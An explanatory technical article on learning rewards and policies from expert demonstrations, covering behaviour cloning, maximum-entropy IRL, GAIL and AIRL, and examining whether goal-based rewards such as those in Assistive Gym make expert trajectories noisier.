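# Reward learning from sparse, goal-based rewards and noisy expert trajectories

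## Learning from an expert when the reward is hidden

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after it acts, and learns to act in ways that earn more reward. Someone has to write the reward function first, which is much harder than demonstrating the task when the task is driving a car or feeding a patient. Two families of methods instead learn from expert trajectories, or demonstrations, each of which records the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took in one episode. Imitation learning copies the expert's behaviour, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains it.

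Most tests of these methods use simulated robots that run, hop or walk and can earn reward at every step. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) observed in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that the vast majority of the imitation literature concentrates on continuous control, where each action is a set of real-valued motor commands. In *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gui and Doshi (2023) studied tasks that give reward only when a goal is completed and stated that these produce "much more noisy expert trajectories".

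The argument from that remark is that goal-only reward makes the expert's data noisier, noisier data make imitation and IRL harder, and good scores on the running and hopping benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how a method will do on goal-based tasks. Each step can fail separately. An expert might behave cleanly under a goal-only reward, a method might cope with the noise, or a method might fail on goal-based tasks for reasons unrelated to noise. Telling these cases apart takes some vocabulary and a working knowledge of the main algorithms.

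### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a starting state and a number of steps $T$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. When the agent follows a policy it traces out a trajectory $\tau$, and the return of that trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

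$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps later adds about 0.66 to the return. With $\gamma = 1$, the delay makes no difference.

The action value $Q(s, a)$ is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a given policy. $Q^*$ is the action value under the best possible policy, and an optimal agent always picks an action with the highest $Q^*$. An action that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value because of the states it leads to, and any agent working towards a distant goal depends on this.

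The setup for learning from an expert is the same as above, except that the learner does not know $r$ and has a set of demonstrations instead. Some methods also need the transition probabilities, and others need a simulator to practise in.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning treats the demonstrations as a labelled data set, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. It trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ by adjusting the parameters $\theta$ to maximise the sum of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the recorded state-action pairs. It needs no reward, simulator or knowledge of the transitions.

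In cloning, errors compound. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb soon faces a view of the road that no recording contains, so it has no label to go by and drifts further. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared cloning with their own method on nine simulated control tasks. On the 3D humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. But on Reacher, where an arm must touch a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than their method.

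### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

IRL has to deal with an awkward fact from the start: many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose. They assumed a reward of the form $\theta^\top f(s)$, a weighted sum of measurable features of the state, and asked for a probability distribution over trajectories that has the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Many distributions meet that condition. They took the one with the highest entropy, which commits itself to nothing beyond the match. When every action has a certain outcome, that distribution is

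$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp\left(R_\theta(\tau)\right)}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\left(R_\theta(\tau')\right)$$

where the sum runs over all trajectories that the environment allows and the return is undiscounted.

So the model expert favours trajectories with high returns, but it is not optimal. Two trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one whose return is higher by 1 is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The scale of the reward therefore affects how the expert behaves. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the factor of $e$ to $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and makes the model expert almost deterministic. The same change would not affect the behaviour of an agent that always takes the best action.

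The algorithm looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of the log-likelihood has a simple form, the expert's average feature totals minus the model's:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \tilde{f} - \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}\left[f(\tau)\right]$$

In each round, the algorithm computes how the model expert would behave under the current weights. It then compares the model's feature totals with the real expert's and raises the weight of any feature that the real expert meets more often than the model does. The rounds stop when the totals agree.

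Listing every trajectory is hopeless in all but tiny problems, so the first part of each round works backwards from the last step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the recursion. For certain outcomes and no discounting it reads

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

with a value of zero after the final step, and the model expert's policy is $\pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s))$. This is the usual calculation of optimal values with one change: a smoothed maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, takes the place of the maximum over actions. The method returns the weights, hence a reward function, and the policy comes along with them. The price is that a planning problem sits inside every round of learning.

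Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model taxi drivers' routes. They tracked 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states, and described each route by 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips kept back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Every trip had a destination, so the task was in a sense goal-based, but the model assigned a negative reward to each road segment along the way rather than a single reward on arrival.

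The formula for $p_\theta(\tau)$ fails when transitions are random. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1 or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. If the formula is just multiplied by the probability of each outcome, the model treats the shortcut's good outcome as something the agent can choose for a small penalty, so it can predict that the agent takes the shortcut. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL, Ziebart's later version, fixes this by letting each action depend only on what has happened so far. The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic. New work still often starts from the causal version, for instance *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

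### Adversarial imitation: GAIL and AIRL

Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should pay for that inner planning problem if all they want in the end is a policy. Their method, GAIL, trains two things in turn. One is the learner's policy. The other is a discriminator $D(s, a)$, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round; the convention here is the one in later papers.) The discriminator's objective is

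$$\max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

The learner then takes a step of ordinary reinforcement learning with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as its reward, collects fresh trajectories in the simulator, and the discriminator trains again on those. Suppose the expert visits some state-action pair three times as often as the learner does. The best discriminator gives that pair $D = 0.75$, for a reward of about 1.39, while a pair that both visit equally often has $D = 0.5$ and a reward of about 0.69. The learner therefore shifts towards pairs it visits less often than the expert does. Ho and Ermon show that, when the discriminator is optimal, this procedure reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the distributions of state-action pairs that the learner and the expert visit.

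GAIL uses demonstrations and a simulator to train a policy. On the harder of the nine tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, from demonstrations of only about 50 state-action pairs each. But it needed roughly as many simulated steps as training the expert from the true reward had taken. It also doesn't produce a usable reward. Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, so the training signal is the same for all of them.

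Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would survive. Their method, AIRL, keeps the objective above but forces $D$ into a particular shape:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

With this form of $D$, the learner's reward, $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The first term is a learned reward and the second is a bonus for unpredictability, so the learner is solving the same problem as the maximum-entropy expert, but it takes a small step towards the solution in each round instead of solving the problem fully.

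At the optimum, $D$ is again 0.5 everywhere, but now $f$ must equal $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the log-probability that the expert takes that action. This is not yet a very good reward, because it favours whatever the expert did in the original environment, even where that would be wrong in another. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into $f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$, where $g$ depends only on the current state and $h$ captures the part that reflects the environment, and they keep $g$. If outcomes are certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states connect in a suitable way, then $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still gives the result in that form.

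Orsini and colleagues later trained more than 500,000 agents with different combinations of design choices, and found that making the discriminator depend on $\pi$ in AIRL's way significantly hurt performance. AIRL's formula for the learner's reward performed best when another trained agent had supplied the demonstrations, but GAIL's formula did better on demonstrations from people.

### Why anyone wants the reward

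Learning the reward adds little when the task is to copy the expert's behaviour in the same environment. Fu and colleagues compared GAIL and AIRL with 50 demonstrations per task, and neither had a clear lead. GAIL scored 1,359 on a four-legged "ant" and 1,643 on the two-legged half-cheetah, while AIRL scored 1,239 and 1,840.

A learned reward is useful when the setting changes, because one can train a new policy on it. In a 2017 experiment with AIRL, an agent had to reach a target in a small maze. The way around a wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the target consistently. The other learned rewards led the agent down the old path, which was now blocked. In a second experiment, two of the ant's legs were shrunk and disabled. GAIL's policy, transferred unchanged, scored −58.8 and did not move the ant forward, whereas a new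 policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130.3 by crawling on the hind legs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward captured a good part of the task but yielded less than half the score.

The other reason, which Gui and Doshi give alongside the first, is to understand what the expert wants. In the taxi study, for example, the fitted weights assigned a penalty in seconds to each kind of turn and road, plus 1.4 seconds for every extra segment. Ziebart and colleagues proposed using the same model to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. A cloned policy could reproduce the turns without providing any such penalties. This use is more demanding, however, because a reward can produce the right behaviour and still misdescribe what the expert wanted.

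### A line with a goal

One small task is enough to work through the derivations by hand. The environment is an unbounded row of cells numbered by the integers. The agent starts in cell 0, and the goal is cell 4. Its two actions, left and right, always move it one cell. An episode lasts exactly six steps. If the agent enters cell 4, it stays there for the remaining steps; it still picks left or right, but the choice has no effect.

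The shortest route to the goal is four steps to the right, so the expert can take one step to the left, undo it, and still arrive on the sixth and last step. With two choices at each of six steps, there are $2^6 = 64$ possible trajectories, few enough to count. All episodes have the same length, so length doesn't indicate success, and the transitions are deterministic, so the maximum-entropy formula applies without modification. The task doesn't have a reward function yet. We can give a single reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for every step outside it, or a reward for each cell of progress. Since the rest of the task stays the same, any difference in the expert's behaviour must come from the reward.

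## Sparse, delayed and goal-based rewards

One of the robots in *BEE* (2026) learns to put a phone on charge. Its reward is 0 on every step except the one that completes the task, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. This reward is sparse, delayed and goal-based. These are three different properties, though researchers often use the words interchangeably. To test the claim that goal-only rewards make experts noisy, one first has to know which property would cause the noise.

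### Five properties

A sparse reward is the same, usually zero, on almost every step. Its opposite, a dense reward, varies from step to step with how well the agent is doing. A reward can be sparse without being delayed or goal-based. For example, a fine for running a red light is sparse, but the driver could be fined immediately, and the fine doesn't depend on whether the driver reaches the destination.

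A delayed reward arrives some time after the actions that earned it. A reward can be delayed without being sparse. Suppose a heating controller gets a score every minute for a room's temperature. The scores change all the time, but each depends mostly on what the boiler did half an hour earlier.

A terminal reward comes at the end of the episode. In *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) withheld the ordinary step-by-step rewards and gave their sum when the episode ended. This reward is sparse, delayed and terminal. But if the withheld rewards were for running fast, their sum isn't goal-based, and it doesn't simply mark success or failure, because it can take any value.

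A goal-based reward depends on whether the agent has reached a specified target or how far away it still is. Such a reward can be dense, for example when it equals the negative distance to the target. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) tests this dense reward on two tasks in which a simulated arm reaches for a point. Training the baseline method on it instead of the original sparse reward made the gap between the baseline and the paper's own, better-performing method 3.6 times smaller. The goal was the same under both rewards, so the baseline's difficulty came at least partly from sparsity.

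A binary reward has two values, one for success and one for failure. A tennis player who scores 1 for each ball returned and 0 for each miss has a binary reward that is neither sparse nor terminal. A feeding robot rewarded in proportion to the food it delivers would have a goal-based reward that is not binary.

Researchers disagree about whether a reward with a constant penalty per step is sparse or dense. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "sparse" for a reward of −1 per step and +100 at the target, given to an agent that turns a crystal to a target orientation. *Sight Over Site* (2025), on robots that look for a good position from which to inspect something, lists a penalty of 0.05 per step as "dense". Both labels are defensible. The penalty is the same whichever way the agent moves, so it doesn't indicate where the target is, but the agent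 receives it at every step before arrival, so taking longer lowers the total reward.

A sparse reward is one that rarely changes, so the constant cost counts as sparse. It is also goal-based if it stops at the goal. The crystal-turning agent learned more slowly from this cost than from a dense reward, but performed equally well by the end of training.

### Four rewards for the line

In the line task the agent has six steps to get from cell 0 to cell 4, where it then stays. Let $s$ be the cell before a step and $s'$ the cell after it. Four rewards suit the goal:

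$$r_{\text{arrival}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \neq 4 \text{ and } s' = 4 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s' \neq 4 \\ 0 & \text{if } s' = 4 \end{cases}$$

$$r_{\text{progress}} = |4 - s| - |4 - s'| \qquad r_{\text{distance}} = -|4 - s'|$$

Every action has a certain outcome, so $s'$ follows from $s$ and $a$, and all four are reward functions in the usual sense. The arrival reward is goal-based without being terminal: an agent that goes straight to cell 4 collects it on the fourth step and has two steps left. These are the undiscounted returns of three trajectories:

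| Reward | Right four times, then waits in cell 4 | Left once, then right five times | Right and left in turn, never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step cost | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| Progress | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Distance | −6 | −15 | −21 |

Two of the rewards make the detour costly, the step cost and the distance. The other two do not, although the progress reward changes sign as soon as the agent turns the wrong way. The step to the left costs 1 and the step back earns it again. Over the whole episode the intermediate distances cancel, and the return is $4 - |4 - s_6|$, where $s_6$ is the final cell. Only the end point matters. An agent that finishes in cell 2 gets a return of 2 for a failed attempt, while under the arrival reward it gets nothing. (Adding a progress term to some other reward is a form of potential-based shaping, which under suitable conditions leaves optimal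 behaviour unchanged.)

The step cost and the distance reward also differ in how they score detours. An agent can take its one step to the left from cell 0, 1, 2 or 3 and still arrive in time. The step cost gives all four detours a return of −5. The distance reward gives them −15, −13, −11 and −9, because an early detour keeps the agent far from the goal for longer. A designer who uses minus the distance as a convenient hint therefore also rewards late detours more than early ones, perhaps without meaning to.

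If rewards are discounted with $\gamma = 0.9$, the arrival reward contributes 0.73 to the return when the agent goes straight to the goal and 0.59 when it makes a detour. The detour now lowers the return under the progress reward as well. So whether an expert has a reason to avoid detours depends on both the reward and the discount factor.

So a reward's density doesn't reliably indicate how strongly it favours a direct route. The sparse step penalty lowers the return of every detour, whereas the dense, undiscounted progress reward gives a detour the same return as the shortest route.

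Practical tasks use all of these ingredients, often together. In one task in *BEE*, a robot aligns a cloth with a target region and receives a progress reward equal to the increase in alignment since the last step. A trial counts as a success if the overlap, the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds 0.85 at any point. The reaching task in *LapGym* (2023), a simulator for keyhole surgery, weights the distance to the target by −1, the change in that distance by −10 and success by +100. Setting the first two weights to zero would make the reward sparse without changing the goal or the robot.

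### The usual test environments

The running and hopping benchmarks have no target state. Farama's *Hopper* page, in the documentation for the Gymnasium library of test environments, gives the reward for a simulated leg that hops to the right. On each step, the leg earns 1 for being "healthy", plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for the force it uses. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the torso sinks below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians.

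A hopper that stood still for the whole episode would earn a reward of almost 1,000. The expert hopper that Gui and Doshi used averaged 3,606, so if it stayed upright throughout, it moved at about 2.6 metres per second. The task has no finishing point, and moving faster always earns more.

The rewards for the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant follow the same pattern of forward speed plus a bonus for staying healthy. HalfCheetah has no such bonus. Its reward depends essentially on forward speed alone, according to *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). The paper also gives formulas for several tasks with a target.

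Two of those tasks, Reacher and LunarLander, are well-established tests. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target, and the reward is the negative of the distance from its fingertip to the target, minus a penalty for effort. In LunarLander, a spacecraft must settle on a landing pad. Its score falls as its distance from the pad, speed and tilt increase, and rises by 10 for each leg on the ground. The reward is the change in that score, minus a penalty for firing the engines, so it is a progress reward. Gui and Doshi contrast the running benchmarks with goal-based tasks and group LunarLander with the running benchmarks, but it belongs with the goal-based tasks.

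The other commonly used environments are all goal-based, and some come in two versions. In Fetch, a robot arm reaches for a point or moves a block to one. In Adroit, a simulated hand opens a door, swings a hammer, turns a pen or moves a ball. AntMaze puts the ant in a maze, and MountainCar has a car too weak to drive straight up a hill.

| Environment | Reward on each step | Goal-based | Sparse |
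|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2d, Ant | Forward speed plus a bonus for staying healthy, minus effort | No | No |
| HalfCheetah | Forward speed, minus effort | No | No |
| Reacher | Minus distance, minus effort | Yes | No |
| LunarLander | Progress in a landing score, minus fuel | Yes | No |
| MountainCar | −1 until the car reaches the flag | Yes | Yes, but never zero |
| Fetch, sparse version | −1 away from the target, 0 at it | Yes | Yes |
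| Fetch, dense version | Minus distance | Yes | No |
| Adroit, sparse version | One fixed value until the task is done, another once it is | Yes | Yes |
| Adroit, dense version | Distance terms plus bonuses for partial success | Yes | No |
| AntMaze | 1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

MountainCar and AntMaze show why designers sometimes choose a sparse reward. In MountainCar, the car has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, and in AntMaze, the path to the goal can lead away from it. A reward equal to the negative straight-line distance to the goal would penalize both moves.

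However, experiments in the same environment can use different rewards, so the environment's name doesn't identify the reward. In *PROF* (2025), a language model writes reward functions as code, and for one AntMaze data set it wrote a dense reward that differs from AntMaze's own. The main term is three times the reduction in the ant's distance from the goal, and other terms penalize bad posture, effort and speed.

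### Assistive Gym, a harder case

The goal-based tasks in Gui and Doshi's experiments come from Assistive Gym, a simulator of robots that help people with everyday activities. In the three tasks they used, a Sawyer robot arm spoons food into a person's mouth, wipes the person's arm with a washcloth, or scratches an itch while the person holds still. They wrote that the agent in this environment "only receives a positive reward after the completion of the goal". If that means what it seems to, the three tasks resemble the phone charger.

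The simulator's own paper, *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), describes the rewards differently. The feeding robot earns reward for moving the spoon closer to the mouth as well as for getting food into it. The bathing robot earns reward for approaching the person's body and for wiping along the arm. The scratching robot earns reward for approaching the itch, pressing with less than 10 newtons and making small scratching motions. An episode lasts 200 steps, or 20 seconds.

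The simulator also subtracts penalties on every step for treatment the person would dislike. Each penalty is a measured quantity times a weight. The weight is 0.25 for the speed of the robot's hand, 0.01 for force away from the target, 0.05 for excessive force near it, and 1 for both food spilled on the person and food that enters the mouth too fast.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* writes the feeding reward out as a formula and refers readers to the simulator's public code for the details. With simpler symbols it is

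$$r = -w_d \, \lVert p_{\text{target}} - p_{\text{spoon}} \rVert \; - \; w_a \, \lVert a \rVert \; + \; w_f \, r_{\text{food}} \; + \; r_{\text{pref}}$$

where the $p$ are positions, the $w$ are weights, $r_{\text{food}}$ depends on how much food is in the mouth and how much on the floor, and $r_{\text{pref}}$ collects the penalties. The scratching reward has the same form, with a term for scratching in place of the one for food. The first term is the distance reward from the line task.

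This formula may explain Gui and Doshi's description. The distance term, the effort term and the penalties can never be positive, so the total is negative on every step until some food reaches the mouth, and the robot does have to wait for a positive reward. But the reward still guides the robot, because it becomes less negative as the spoon approaches the mouth.

The robot also receives the positive part of the reward before it completes the task. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) lists the thresholds at which a trial counts as a success: 75% of the food in the mouth, 25 scratching motions near the itch, or 30% of the markers wiped off the arm. The reward has no such threshold. The robot receives credit for scratching motions long before the twenty-fifth, and a robot that wipes off 29% of the markers fails but receives nearly as much reward as one that wipes off 30%.

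Gui and Doshi's results suggest that they did not change the reward for their experiments to one that stays at zero until the task is completed. With such a reward, a policy that hardly ever completes the task would average close to zero, but a policy that acted at random averaged −106 on feeding, −21 on bathing and −32 on scratching.

Other users of the simulator describe its reward the same way its designers do. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024), which adapts the scratching task, calls it "a dense reward at each timestep". *PrefCLM* (2024) lists a penalty for the distance between the robot's hand and the mouth first among its feeding terms. *Assistax* (2025), a newer benchmark for assistive robots, gives even more weight to the person's preferences, allotting the preference terms 40% to 50% of the maximum reward per step.

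Assistive Gym's reward is therefore goal-based but not sparse, binary or terminal. Some of the reward is still delayed, because the robot has to carry the spoon to the mouth before any food can go in, but the robot is also rewarded as it approaches. An expert trained on this reward may still behave erratically, for instance because the task is hard to learn, but not because it received no reward until it completed the goal.

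## What a noisy expert is, and the experiment behind the claim

Gui and Doshi wrote that goal-based tasks produce noisier expert trajectories, but they didn't say what kind of noise they meant. A feeding robot might have a shaky hand, follow a mediocre plan precisely, or feed most people well but drop the spoon in front of the rest. All three depart from optimal behaviour, but a learner would have to deal with each differently.

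### Kinds of noise and how to measure them

An expert that normally takes the right action slips when it takes another at random. Suppose the expert in the line task steps left by mistake one time in ten. It goes straight to the goal in $0.9^4 = 65.6\%$ of episodes, makes one detour and still arrives in 23.6%, and fails in the remaining 10.8%. One can measure slips by putting the expert in the same state many times and counting how often its action changes. Some slips do more harm than others, so it is more informative to weight each by its action gap, the difference in long-run value between the best action and the one taken.

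A consistently weaker policy makes the same mistakes in every episode. For example, an expert that always steps left before heading for the goal always arrives on the sixth step. Its returns never vary, so its weakness shows only in comparison with a better expert's average return.

Other experts do well in most episodes and fail outright in a few. The success rate directly measures how often they fail. Plotting the return of each episode also helps, because good and failed episodes tend to form two separate clumps.

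A detour is harmless if it doesn't lower the return, as when the agent steps left and then right under the undiscounted arrival reward. The ratio of the path's length to the shortest possible length still reveals such detours.

Demonstrations can also disagree because they mix several valid strategies. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, all of them may have behaved perfectly, but their actions in front of the obstacle conflict, and the average of those actions leads straight into it. Grouping whole trajectories by similarity separates the two strategies, which is impossible when looking at each state in isolation.

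People's actions often depend on more than the current state. Imagine someone on the line who reaches cell 1, goes back to cell 0 to check a door, and then walks to the goal. This person leaves cell 1 twice, once to the left and once to the right. A learner that considers only the current cell would model this as a coin toss, although the plan was completely predictable. The size of the effect is

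$$I(a_t; h_t \mid s_t) = H(a_t \mid s_t) - H(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened before step $t$ and $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the action in bits. In cell 1, the first term is one bit and the second is zero. In practice, one can train two models to predict the expert's next action, one with the history and one without, and compare them on episodes that neither model has seen.

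An expert may also act flawlessly but be recorded inaccurately. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, studied an intruder that learns a robot's patrol by listening from out of sight. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the intruder can estimate the robot's rough position from one reading and use a change in intensity to tell whether the robot is approaching. Background noise makes both estimates unreliable.

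Their algorithm therefore calculates how probable each possible trajectory is, given the sounds and the current estimate of the reward, rather than using only the most likely patrol. It averages the trajectories' features, weighted by those probabilities, fits new reward weights by maximum-entropy IRL, and repeats. There are usually too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm samples them.

Measuring this kind of noise requires an observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading for each state and action. One can estimate this model by running the sensor alongside a more accurate instrument. Some recording errors are obvious without this model. For example, a record of 0, 1, 3, 4 in the line task must be wrong, because the agent moves only one cell at a time.

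The kind of noise can matter more than the amount. Perdikis (2023), in *Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards*, gave maximum-entropy IRL 200 demonstrations of a walk across a five-by-five grid. The thesis tested three kinds of noise, with 100 runs at each noise level, and checked whether an agent that was optimal for the recovered reward would reach the goal:

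- **Random slips:** No run failed until the expert acted at random on 70% of its steps, when two runs failed. At 80%, 17 failed.
- **Bad trajectories:** In a share of the demonstrations, the expert took a wrong action half the time. No run failed, even when 80% of the demonstrations were of this kind.
- **A distorted policy:** All 200 demonstrations came from a policy with the same random distortions. Some runs failed even when each entry in the policy had only a 5% chance of being changed.

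A likely reason is that slips point in all directions and partly cancel over 200 demonstrations, whereas a mistake that recurs in every demonstration looks like a preference. The distortions also changed the recovered reward less than the slips did, by at most about 35% compared with 120%, so a small error in the reward can do more damage than a large one.

These results come from one small grid with artificial experts. Perdikis also let each demonstration run for up to 25,000 steps, so even an expert that slipped constantly had time to reach the goal by chance. The "bad" trajectories were therefore long but successful, and the experiment doesn't show how well IRL works with failed episodes.

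### Why the spread of returns can mislead

Researchers usually summarise an expert by the average and standard deviation of its return. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical episode's return lies from the average. The table below gives both for five experts on the line. The reward is the step cost, which subtracts 1 for every step that ends outside the goal.

| Expert | Success rate | Average return | Standard deviation |
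|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left by mistake one time in ten | 89% | −3.8 | 1.1 |
| Always steps left first | 100% | −5 | 0 |
| Perfect in 90% of episodes, never arrives in the rest | 90% | −3.3 | 0.9 |
| Goes back once from cell 1 to check a door | 100% | −5 | 0 |
| Perfect, but starts at random in cell 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 100% | −1.5 | 1.1 |

The last expert never makes a mistake, yet its returns vary as much as those of the expert that slips, because an episode that starts in cell 3 earns a higher return than one that starts in cell 0. Under the arrival reward, the same expert would earn 1 in every episode, so its returns would not vary.

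The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s_0)\right] + \operatorname{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_0]\right)$$

The first part is the variation that remains when the expert repeats the task from the same starting state $s_0$. It comes from the expert's randomness and any randomness in the environment. The second part is the variation between starting states. The variance of 1.28 for the expert that slips is all in the first part, while the variance of 1.25 for the perfect expert with random starts is all in the second. With a simulator, one can measure the first part directly by rerunning the expert from the same starting state.

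This matters for Assistive Gym because its starting conditions vary widely. According to Erickson and colleagues, the simulator picks a male or female body at random and gives the person a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion. It also randomises the angle of the head for feeding, the way the person lies for bed bathing, and the position of the itch along the right arm for scratching. Before each task, it moves the robot's hand by up to 5 centimetres along each axis. An itch underneath the upper arm is harder to reach than one on top, so even an excellent robot would earn different returns from one episode to the next. The simulated hopper, by contrast, starts every episode in almost the same upright pose.

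### The experts that Gui and Doshi used

Gui and Doshi tested VLB-IRL, which learns a reward and a policy together by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the expert's trajectories. For the running and hopping robots and LunarLander, they took trained agents from RL-Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. The clean experts for the four robots came from TD3, an algorithm whose policy always takes the same action in a given state. The clean LunarLander expert came from PPO, whose policy draws its action from a probability distribution.

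For the three assistive tasks, they trained their own experts with SAC, an algorithm that adds a bonus for unpredictability to the policy's reward. They then recorded 50 episodes.

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so the last column shows the expert's standard deviation divided by the gap between its average return and that of a policy that acts at random.

| Task | Random policy | Expert | Deviation as a share of the gap |
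|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 22 | 3,606 ± 4 | 0.1% |
| Walker2d | 1 | 4,836 ± 52 | 1.1% |
| HalfCheetah | −282 | 9,715 ± 154 | 1.5% |
| Ant | −60 | 5,547 ± 1,377 | 25% |
| LunarLander | −196 | 267 ± 13 | 2.8% |
| Feeding | −106 | 118 ± 30 | 14% |
| Bed bathing | −21 | 68 ± 37 | 42% |
| Itch scratching | −32 | 62 ± 29 | 31% |

These figures appear to support the claim, with two exceptions. The assistive experts' spreads range from 14% to 42%, while three of the four locomotion experts stay below 2%. The Ant expert varies more than the feeding expert, even though Ant's reward is dense and has no goal. LunarLander is a goal-based task, but its expert has a spread of under 3%.

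Random starts alone could also produce numbers of this size. On the line, a random policy that starts in cell 0, 1, 2 or 3 averages −4.4 under the step cost. The perfect expert in the last row of the earlier table therefore has a spread of 38% on this measure, more than the feeding and scratching experts have.

Ant's spread may come from a few failed episodes. If the ant earned 5,900 in 94 of 100 episodes and nothing in the other six, its average would be 5,546 and its standard deviation 1,401, close to the reported figures. Such an expert would be very steady except when it fell over, but it could have the same average and standard deviation as one that performs erratically all the time.

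### Noisy experts on the locomotion tasks

Gui and Doshi also tested the methods on demonstrations they described as noisy, which came from agents trained with a different algorithm. PPO replaced TD3 for the four robots, and A2C, an older relative of PPO, replaced PPO for LunarLander. The reward didn't change. The table gives the average returns of the noisy experts and of three methods that learned from them.

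| Task | Noisy expert | GAIL | IQ-Learn | VLB-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,410 ± 10 | 2,644 | 2,617 | 2,786 |
| Walker2d | 3,874 ± 166 | 3,489 | 3,613 | 3,695 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,949 ± 383 | 2,683 | 3,202 | 3,376 |
| Ant | 4,588 ± 1,258 | 3,884 | 4,739 | 5,125 |
| LunarLander | 241 ± 46 | 238 | – | 238 |

The noisy Hopper expert looks much more like a consistently weaker policy than an erratic one. Its return is a third lower than the clean expert's, but the standard deviation is only 0.4% of the gap between its return and the random policy's, so any randomness in its actions had almost no effect on its return. The noisy HalfCheetah expert is also much weaker, with about 30% of the clean expert's return, and it is less steady. On Ant, the noisy expert's standard deviation is slightly smaller than the clean expert's.

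This experiment therefore mainly tests whether a method can learn from a less skilled expert. That is useful, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would handle frequent slips or failed episodes.

VLB-IRL had the highest average return on each of the four robots. It beat the noisy expert by about 16% on Hopper, 14% on HalfCheetah and 12% on Ant. Earlier methods also beat the noisy expert on some robots, so the results don't support Gui and Doshi's broad conclusion that these methods fail to generalise well from noisy demonstrations. GAIL beat the noisy expert by 10% on Hopper. IQ-Learn, which learns action values directly from the demonstrations and needs no discriminator, beat it by 9% on Hopper and also did better than the noisy experts on HalfCheetah and Ant. No method beat the noisy expert on Walker2d, and the methods had nearly equal returns on LunarLander.

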